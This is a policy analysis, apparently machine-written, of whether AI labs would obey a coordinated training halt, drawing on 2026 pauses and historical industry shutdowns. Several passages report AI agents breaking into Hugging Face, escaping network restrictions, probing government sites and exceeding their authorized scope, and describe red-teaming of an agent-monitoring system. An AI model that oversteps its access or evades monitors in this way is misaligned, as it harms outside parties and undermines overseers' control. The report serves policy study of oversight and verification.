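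In a post on X, Sam Altman welcomed a federal AI safety framework but wrote that companies should start work on safety measures without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He added, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He wanted government support for international coordination, but thought companies should first do what they could themselves.

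Altman proposed only modest steps for OpenAI to take alone, however. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, and he expected progress to remain rapid. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to increase capability significantly. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for good results. A company can probably carry out such checks and stay competitive even if its rivals don't slow down, but Altman's post doesn't show that it could stay competitive if it stopped for several months.

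Musk suggested that companies withhold new capabilities from the public while research continues. They would lose some sales but little of their competitive position, and the public would still be exposed to accidents involving unreleased models. Roughly 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't endorse the call. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a company that sells one will fall behind. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* paraphrases him as comparing AI to cars and saying that giving up on building better cars is quite different from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe.

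His argument works best when the customer is the one at risk. In July the victims were outside companies, and most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had never sold. Customers can punish a developer for such an accident only indirectly, and only if they hear about it.

Accounts of Google's position conflict. Demis Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's call, but Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind is not endorsing an industry slowdown and that Google's leaders still emphasize acceleration. Hassabis may have been giving his own view rather than company policy. Semafor reported in February that he and Amodei had both suggested that no company could slow development without input from regulators. That suggestion explains why Google might not stop alone, but it doesn't commit Google to stopping if everyone else did.

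### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to slow its training, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan reported that it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Axios, Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Holland & Knight add that the company paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next-generation model, and slowed its broader development work.

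OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, after further incidents in which its agents had escaped network restrictions or probed US government sites. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a nearly finished product probably cost OpenAI more than delaying a training run by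 two weeks.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models during these months. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to the Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, iClarified reported, and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. More Gemini 4 models followed in October and November. But Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

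OpenAI's pause didn't stop its competitors from releasing models. In August, customers could still get new ones from Meta or xAI. These releases don't show how fast Google, Meta and xAI were training at the time, because a developer finishes most of a model's training before releasing it.

Anthropic's slowdown came later and went deeper into the development process. Mynavi News reported that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developer intends, and to better protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. If the improvements aren't good enough in January, Anthropic plans to wait longer.

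Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Transfers on that scale are harder to dismiss as publicity than a promise, because they take people away from building the next product. But the company kept its small-scale research and development going, so its researchers could still look for better methods to use in January.

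Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before it helps to build a successor. It is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. Anthropic may think it can't wait longer while its rivals have no such rule, though a first trial might be short for other reasons.

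Anthropic made these changes nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone. The two decisions are compatible because a binding promise might have forced the company to stop at the worst moment for an unknown time, whereas it could choose the date and length of the November delay. If a leading developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. In that time, the company can see what its rivals do and decide whether to wait longer.

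### Whether these companies would obey an order

The pauses show that a developer can stop some of its training for weeks while its rivals continue, so fear of losing ground doesn't always prevent a pause. In the two-firm model, this means that either the loss from a brief stop was small enough for the companies to accept, or they expected to lose more by carrying on.

But both companies slowed after incidents involving their own systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders, and Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic, as Outlook India reported. A developer in that position has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals. It may not trust its own model, and a second break-in could damage its reputation and bring lawsuits. An industry-wide halt would also bind developers that had no accidents and thought their own models were safe. It could last much longer than six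 weeks, and a company couldn't end it when a competitor pulled ahead.

Promises that depend on rivals are even weaker evidence. They require almost nothing of a company until the condition is met, and the company can rewrite them before then, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Some executives who say they would slow down together surely mean it, but an executive who had no intention of slowing could say the same thing and not have to act on it as long as one rival kept going.

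Government restrictions on releases in the summer of 2026 provide a closer comparison. After export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had judged its capabilities similar, Nolan reported. Both companies complied with restrictions that left competitors free to sell. But officials can see immediately whether a model is on sale, so neither company had much chance of cheating unnoticed. A secret training run would be harder to detect, and its rewards might be much larger.

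Anthropic has also shown that it will refuse a government demand despite serious consequences. In February it declined to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, Desmarais reported, although some users boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Claude.

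That dispute was about access to a model, not a law against training. Still, a rival took business from a company that the government had singled out, and an order covering every developer is meant to prevent that kind of loss. The dispute also suggests that a developer's response to an order would depend partly on whether its leaders thought the order was right.

### The argument over motives

Critics doubted that the companies' calls to slow down were really about safety. Clubic reported that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and talking up a potential market of $30 trillion,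 and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also thinks every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, since it would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported that another official, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that new rules could keep smaller competitors out.

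Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, praised Amodei's second essay but pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, the industry drafted that bill in October, and it would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes to see whether Anthropic would support it, and predicted that it wouldn't. Amodei has said that advocating such legislation will be one of his top priorities.

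Amodei's defenders reply that a commercial interest doesn't rule out sincere concern. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest and points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed his September essay to help the listing. A slower product schedule also isn't an obvious way to attract investors, although a warning that a company's models are dangerously powerful also advertises them.

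The prospect of a stock market listing could even make caution more sincere. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that companies sometimes seek regulation for their own advantage, but sometimes act out of prudence before a listing, when they are unsure that financial markets will support them. A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from an accident like OpenAI's, so slowing down would serve both safety and its owners.

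The dispute over motives matters more for whether a halt would be fair than for whether companies would comply. A leading company that expected a halt to preserve its position would have a selfish reason to obey, provided it trusted the others to stop. If the critics are right about Anthropic and OpenAI, it would be harder to persuade Meta, xAI and any other developer that a halt would keep behind them.

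## How rivals could be assured that everyone has stopped

A developer willing to stop alongside its rivals still needs good reason to believe that they have stopped. Whether it has one depends heavily on how the government writes the order. The order needs a trigger, a list of covered firms, a definition of the banned activity, a way to check compliance, a penalty and a rule for restarting. A gap in any of these can let a firm gain on the others, often without breaking the law.

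### What the order has to define

The trigger is the event that starts the halt, such as a date, an accident or a test result. A date is clear, but a firm that knows it in advance can prepare. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might generate training data early and store it. If the order exempted training runs already under way, every firm would also have a reason to start one just before the halt.

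A trigger based on capability is harder to anticipate but also harder to measure. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of a "highly capable" model is that AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. On 5 November it published an estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The true figure could easily be above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A halt with the same trigger might have started with a long dispute over whether it applied.

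The AI Futures Project would start pacing aggressively at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They also see a danger in waiting for it, because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached this one.

A law can define which firms a halt covers by the size of their training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed safety rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that today's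 frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold, and that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

The critic was attacking sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. If the bill kept the revenue and spending tests from June, most small companies would be exempt regardless of the FLOP threshold. But those tests would also exempt a well-funded newcomer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget, which could keep training during a halt while the established developers stopped.

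A revenue test could also miss a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it may earn little from models it gives away. If it kept training during a halt, the other firms would lose customers to a free and improving product. Those firms could also build on the new model, unless the order forbade that too, and nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

The order would also have to define the banned activity carefully. If it forbade only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a leading developer whose last model took 10^27 couldn't do a larger run, but a rival whose last model took 2 × 10^26 could still make its next run up to five times as large. Either firm could also keep training an old model in several smaller runs, so the limit would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model, including reinforcement learning.

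A size limit would also miss much of what has recently sped up development. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute and attributed about 80% of it to using AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. A company that stopped its large training runs but let its models keep working on better training methods could come out of the halt well ahead of one that stopped both.

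Internal use matters for the same reason. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased and that the company finished training three of them between July and October. An order that stopped only new releases would have let Anthropic train all three and use them for research. The AI Futures Project's simplest design closes this gap by requiring companies to use their computing power only to run models for outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. A company might evade this rule by having a friendly customer produce training data with its models and then buying the data back. The group would therefore also ban purchases of AI-generated data and training on customers' records.

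A penalty has to outweigh what a firm expects to gain by cheating. A fine alone would leave the violator with its new model. If the order also barred the firm from using or selling anything it had trained illegally, it would gain much less by cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks that, with harsh enough penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how companies use their computing power.

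A temporary halt needs a restart rule, unlike a permanent ban such as the one on "superintelligent" AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose. If each developer may resume when its models pass a safety test, the first to pass gets a head start, which rewards good safety work but also rewards finding a lenient tester. If all must resume together, the least prepared firm delays everyone else, and a lagging firm that wants the halt to continue has little reason to hurry. A fixed end date avoids both problems, but the danger may not have passed by then.

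Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system, companies could do any work that kept them below a maximum level of risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was likely to create over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. The group admits that a hostile government could use these judgments to punish one firm, which would be harder under a limit on computing power that applied to all firms. Firms that doubted the assessors might prefer a cruder rule they could check themselves.

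### Coordinated pausing and its four versions

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that combines a trigger, a stop and a restart rule. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
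4. Developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 most distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary company safety policy. Under such a policy, a developer that discovers a danger in its model stops alone, so it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. If its rivals stop too, an honest result hurts it less, but it still loses time and reveals something about what its model can do. A leading developer that expected its model to fail might put off the test until it had finished another training run.

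Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure makes developers do it. This gives very little assurance to a rival that doubts the others, because it can't check their announcements and they can resume whenever they like. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were similar, except that its rivals had not agreed to do anything in response.

In the second version, the developers agree in advance on the conditions under which all of them will pause. If antitrust law allows such a contract, it can specify the tests, give outsiders access and set damages for a breach. Each firm then has more reason to expect its rivals to stop. But a lawsuit may take years, while a training run may take only months, and a company might decide that a commanding lead was worth the damages. Developers that never signed could still train.

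The New York State Assembly (2026) published a similar call in September, asking all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" open to independent verification. The statement's signers also wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

The third version gives one auditor the job of evaluating several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. Of the private versions, this one should reassure a rival most, because every firm faces the same tests and the auditor can tell each firm that the others have stopped without revealing their secrets. This arrangement also makes the auditor an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached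 no sensitive information.

In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Only this version binds developers that refuse to join, and the state can impose heavier penalties than a contract can. But if the law let each company test its own models, a skeptical rival might trust that arrangement less than a private agreement with a good shared auditor. A legal duty to pause combined with a shared outside auditor would give more assurance than either alone.

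### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives rivals less assurance than even the voluntary version, because no test result under it triggers a pause. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page agreement with no legal force, which Trump called "morally binding". Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

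Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Meta and xAI could therefore hire different auditors, set them different tasks and send the results only to their own directors, in which case neither company would learn much about the other.

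The accord could still lead to something stronger. It provides for regular meetings to set standards and says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A government that later ordered a halt could build on the audit teams if it made them answer to someone outside the company.

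### Amodei's five principles

The five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay would close several of these gaps. The summary that Hot Air reproduces gives more detail on each:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organizations test models for national security risks, including the loss of human control. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
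- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit evaluators from the government or from a licensed private organization.
- **A speed limit.** The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors would apply only to significantly more capable models. An agency could extend it substantially, and some safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting the requirements.

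If the model that Anthropic finished in July was ready on the 31st, then under the 14-day wait that the company is now trying out, the model could have started helping to build its successors on 14 August. A 60-day wait would have lasted until 29 September and a 90-day wait until 29 October, by which time Anthropic had finished training two more models. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to do AI research.

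Even with a waiting period, a company could argue that a new model is only slightly better than the last one, or that its work is safety research. Rivals would want the agency to decide whether such claims are true.

Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping everyone's computing power, so his proposed law wouldn't guarantee a simultaneous stop. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one failed test would stop related work everywhere. Under Amodei's law, the leading developer would know that its rivals will face the same rule later, but it could lose its lead in the meantime.

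Amodei prefers regulation to a voluntary arrangement because it would at least bind companies that refuse to cooperate. He expects voluntary standards to work better if permanent evaluators can verify them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

One objection is that large companies can satisfy such rules on paper. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI safety law alongside its main safety policy. He is probably right about risk reports, which depend heavily on judgment and good faith. A rule against training runs above a certain size is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because an inspector can look for the runs.

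Another objection, made in The American Conservative, is that only wealthy, established companies could afford to comply. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would burden a growing company. They include a risk report at least every six months, disclosure of serious security incidents within 15 days and an independent evaluator. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but a company nearing them might limit its growth to stay below them.

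The American Conservative also compares Amodei's plan to railroad cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. The information that lets rivals verify that everyone has stopped training could likewise let them enforce an agreement to stop competing. Companies could reduce that danger by sending the detailed evidence to a government agency or an independent auditor, which would tell rivals only whether each company has complied.

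### How embedded evaluators have worked so far

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR employees much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can then publicly say whether it thought the redactions were justified.

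METR's November report, a separate project, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

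That reason would be equally valid during a halt, when rivals would most want proof. They would have to accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence. But saying that a company has run no large training job since 1 March reveals far less than explaining why its research is speeding up, so a report on a halt might need fewer redactions than METR's report did.

Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the promised employee-like access in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six evaluators cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. His criticism applies more to a review of everything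 a company does than to a check for large training runs.

Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The American Conservative objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

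Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer commercial ties to the company. Accenture announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude and train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years for the evaluation work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes the sum as at least $1 billion that both companies expect to invest. Either way, a competitor would have reason to prefer an auditor that Anthropic hadn't chosen.

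### What inspectors can and can't verify

Inspectors with good access can probably detect a large training run in a data center they know about. They can estimate its size from the number of chips and the hours they run, without learning the model's architecture. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, 29 days for 10^26 and three days for 10^25. Weekly inspections would almost certainly catch the longest run but could miss the shortest. A lower limit on training compute therefore covers more runs but is harder to enforce, because smaller runs can finish between inspections.

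Companies would keep serving customers during a halt, so an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing, not just whether they are busy. The AI Futures Project would have auditors check that work recorded as customer use comes from customers. METR's present terms at Anthropic exclude customer data, so its team might not be able to make that check. One way around this is to have an AI system inspect the private records and report only whether it found a violation, then erase its memory.

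Auditors also depend on a company's records, which may be incomplete or false. In October, two employees, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, finished three weeks of attacks on the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR, which had found several at Anthropic in March. These tests concerned misbehaving AI, but an auditor relying on the same logs would also have to worry about dishonest managers.

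Researchers have proposed technical checks that rely less on trust. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run had produced the saved weights. The government would also track chip sales, so that no company could collect many chips in secret. Tracking matters because evaluators inside a company may only see the clusters it tells them about.

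The AI Futures Project mentions other tools that need more development. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, can certify which program the chip ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about a computation without revealing the model or data. A network tap records traffic between machines, which may help distinguish training from customer use but could expose users' private data. The group thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country, where a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers. This view is untested because no developer has yet halted under inspection.

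A halt that allows safety research is harder to verify than a complete stop, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the research to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited its rivals. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less useful.

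Inspectors can't stop researchers from working out better training methods on paper during a halt, and the researchers could test those methods when it ended. The firm with the best researchers might therefore gain on the others even if every firm complied fully.

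## What happened when whole industries were told to stop

No government has yet ordered AI developers to stop training, so evidence about how firms respond to a common order has to come from other industries. The ideal case would be one where a government stopped one firm alone and later stopped it along with all its rivals, so that the firm's behavior could be compared. None of the four cases below allows that comparison, but they show who resisted and what each side stood to lose.

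### Carmakers before and after the 1942 order

After Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the US government wanted manufacturers to switch from civilian goods to weapons, but for two years it relied mostly on requests. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, describes how military orders grew while few private businesses changed their factories much. In 1940 President Roosevelt revived an advisory commission made up largely of business executives. The commission could plan the switch but could not force companies to make it, and neither could the agency that replaced it in January 1941. Wanek considers these problems most pressing in the car industry, where the companies' financial interests conflicted with the government's aims.

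A carmaker that switched alone would have lost car sales to its rivals, which may explain some of the reluctance. According to EBSCO, Alfred P. Sloan of General Motors and Henry Ford also deeply distrusted Roosevelt's administration and balked at any help that might seem to push the country into the war.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government replaced requests with orders. Detroit's carmakers had to stop making cars and trucks for civilians on 1 February 1942, eight weeks after the attack, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The new War Production Board (WPB) used "L" orders to end the production of consumer goods such as cars and home appliances (McKinney, 2018, *Order L-208*). The car industry switched from purely commercial work to making only military equipment.

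The carmakers' behavior fits the idea that firms stop more readily when their rivals have to stop too. But the country had also gone to war, and the government had gained the power to compel them and become an enormous customer. Defense spending had risen from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $17.8 billion in 1941, and Roosevelt's new production goals called for an estimated $50–55 billion in 1942. The carmakers also had little to fear from foreign competitors, whose countries were mostly at war as well. Nobody can tell from this case how the carmakers would have reacted to a common order in peacetime with no contracts to replace their sales.

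The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In July 1944, Wanek reports, the WPB adopted policies that let companies build and test commercial models for sale after the war, retool their factories, and make limited amounts of consumer goods with a regional director's approval. Opponents inside the WPB and the armed services thought this was too early. An AI halt would be harder to lift gradually, because a company allowed to build and test its next model would already be doing most of what the halt forbade.

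### The gold mines

The WPB had banned the manufacture of particular goods before, but gold mining was the only industry it closed. Order L-208, issued on 8 October 1942, gave nonessential gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except basic upkeep. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which later reproduced the order, small mines could continue within monthly limits, and a mine was exempt if it held a government serial number marking it as important to the war effort. Anyone who willfully broke the order risked a fine or prison and could lose access to scarce materials.

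The US government wanted to close gold mines to save equipment and free skilled miners for copper and other metals the military needed. Mine owners fought the plan before the War Production Board (WPB) adopted it. Errol MacBoyle, who owned the Idaho Maryland mine in California, went to Washington to lobby against the restrictions. After Senate hearings in May 1942, the owners won a concession on supplies. On 1 October, a WPB official promised a new draft that would give the mines six months to close, but the next day the War Department demanded that they close immediately.

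The mining communities obeyed the order. McKinney writes that an army officer who visited the gold districts received a cordial welcome and met no resistance. Owners and their allies kept lobbying, and in May 1943 thirty senators asked the WPB to withdraw the order, but the mines stayed closed throughout.

This obedience is poor evidence that binding rivals together improves compliance, because gold mines hardly competed for customers. The Idaho Maryland sold all its gold to the US Mint at a price the government had fixed at $35 an ounce. A mine's sales did not depend on whether its neighbor kept digging. In the two-firm model described earlier, the gain from defying the order would be about the same whether the rival complied (T − R) or not (P − S), so the government would have needed about the same penalty per mine to close one as to close them all.

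Foreign mines still caused resentment. The United States was sending mining equipment to South Africa to help keep Britain solvent, and Senator Patrick McCarran of Nevada asked why it was going overseas when American mines needed it. A Wall Street Journal article later attacked the closure order, partly because of this policy. Owners and politicians thought it unfair that South African mines could stay open, even though those mines weren't taking customers from American ones. The complaint would be much stronger if an AI halt left out a foreign rival that was taking customers.

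The government also had unusual control over the mines. By March 1942, earlier orders had cut off new machinery and supplies, so the mines that later sued were running on what they had in stock. A mine that kept digging illegally would also have had to sell its gold, and its usual buyer was the government. An AI developer that trained a model in secret wouldn't need a buyer, since it could use the model for its own research.

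The order achieved little. Before the closure, internal WPB reports suggested it would free 4,000 to 5,000 gold miners for copper mining. By early October, the staff had cut the estimate to 3,270, only 600 of whom had the underground skills that copper mines needed most. Afterwards, one official estimated that 497 gold miners had moved to mines producing strategic metals, while the War Manpower Commission put the number at 1,156. McKinney thinks perhaps no more than 100 stayed for over a year. The WPB concluded that the benefits were small compared with the hardship. A government that halted AI training to move researchers into safety work could have the same problem, because it could end their projects without making them accept new ones.

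The War Production Board granted more exceptions over time. It let the Homestake mine in South Dakota process ore that miners had already broken, and in May 1943 it let the Idaho Maryland mine employ up to 200 men over 40 to help pay for upkeep. These exceptions didn't put other mines at a disadvantage, but a similar exception for one AI developer, even for a good reason such as preserving its equipment, could give it a lead over the rest.

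No mine owner sued the government until 1950, five years after the WPB revoked the order. Several owners claimed that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation, and the Court of Claims agreed in six cases. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing, because it had never occupied the mines or taken their equipment, and the owners' losses were incidental to a reasonable, temporary wartime regulation.

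Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the owners had lost all beneficial use of their mines and the government had obtained everything it wanted from them, so it should pay as if it had seized the mines. Even his argument might not help a halted AI company, which could still earn money from its existing models. But the majority relied heavily on wartime needs, so a company halted in peacetime would argue that its case was different.

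### Deepwater drilling

On 28 May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells in federal waters. Businesses challenged it in court within days. The moratorium applied in water deeper than 500 feet, according to the injunction issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). Companies that drilled in shallower water could continue.

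The challengers sued on 7 June. They were mainly service companies that supported oil and gas operations, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). The same court's *Order and Reasons* (2010) mentions one group of affiliated plaintiffs that ran support vessels, provided services on shore and built ships for deepwater work. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction barring the government from enforcing the moratorium while the case continued. The appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium.

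An industry-wide order keeps each driller from falling behind the others, but it takes away all of a supplier's deepwater customers at once. The suppliers would have been better off if the government had stopped only the company responsible for the accident. Oil companies also depend on the Interior Department for leases and permits, so they may have been less eager than the suppliers to sue it.

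An AI halt could face similar opposition from chipmakers, power companies and data center builders. Stocks slipped in September 2026 after several AI executives endorsed a slowdown, because investors expected it to hurt such businesses. Even if every frontier developer accepted an order to halt, one of their suppliers might persuade a court to suspend it.

Salazar imposed a second moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after the injunction. The district court held his department in contempt for doing so in February 2011, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court reversed that finding in November 2012.

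A 20-day gap between orders could matter a lot in AI. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier could perform about 7 × 10^25 training operations. A developer willing to obey the original order might restart only because it expected its rivals to use the gap. A legislature could reduce this risk by clearly authorizing a halt in advance, so that no agency had to stretch older powers to cover it.

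Foreign oil fields could have gained from a long moratorium because owners can move floating rigs to other countries' waters. But the first moratorium lasted only 25 days before the injunction, too short a time to show how much business the United States would lose.

### The cigarette makers' offer to stop together

Cigarette companies provide the best evidence that rivals may be willing to give something up together. In 1969 the FCC, the federal agency that licenses broadcasters, proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. On 22 July, Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman made a Senate subcommittee an offer on behalf of all nine US manufacturers. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies would end their broadcast advertising on 31 December if the broadcasters agreed, and in any case by September 1970, when their contracts ran out.

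The manufacturers asked for protection from antitrust law in return. According to Time, they worried that broadcasters would sue them for collusion and seek three times their losses. Cigarette commercials brought in about $225 million a year, so damages for one lost year could in theory have reached $675 million. The companies had reason to worry, because the government was then suing carmakers over an agreement on pollution controls, which a later section covers.

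The broadcasters had proposed phasing out the commercials over three years, starting in January 1970, to reduce the financial harm. As in the drilling case, a business that sold to the restricted companies had more to lose than the companies themselves.

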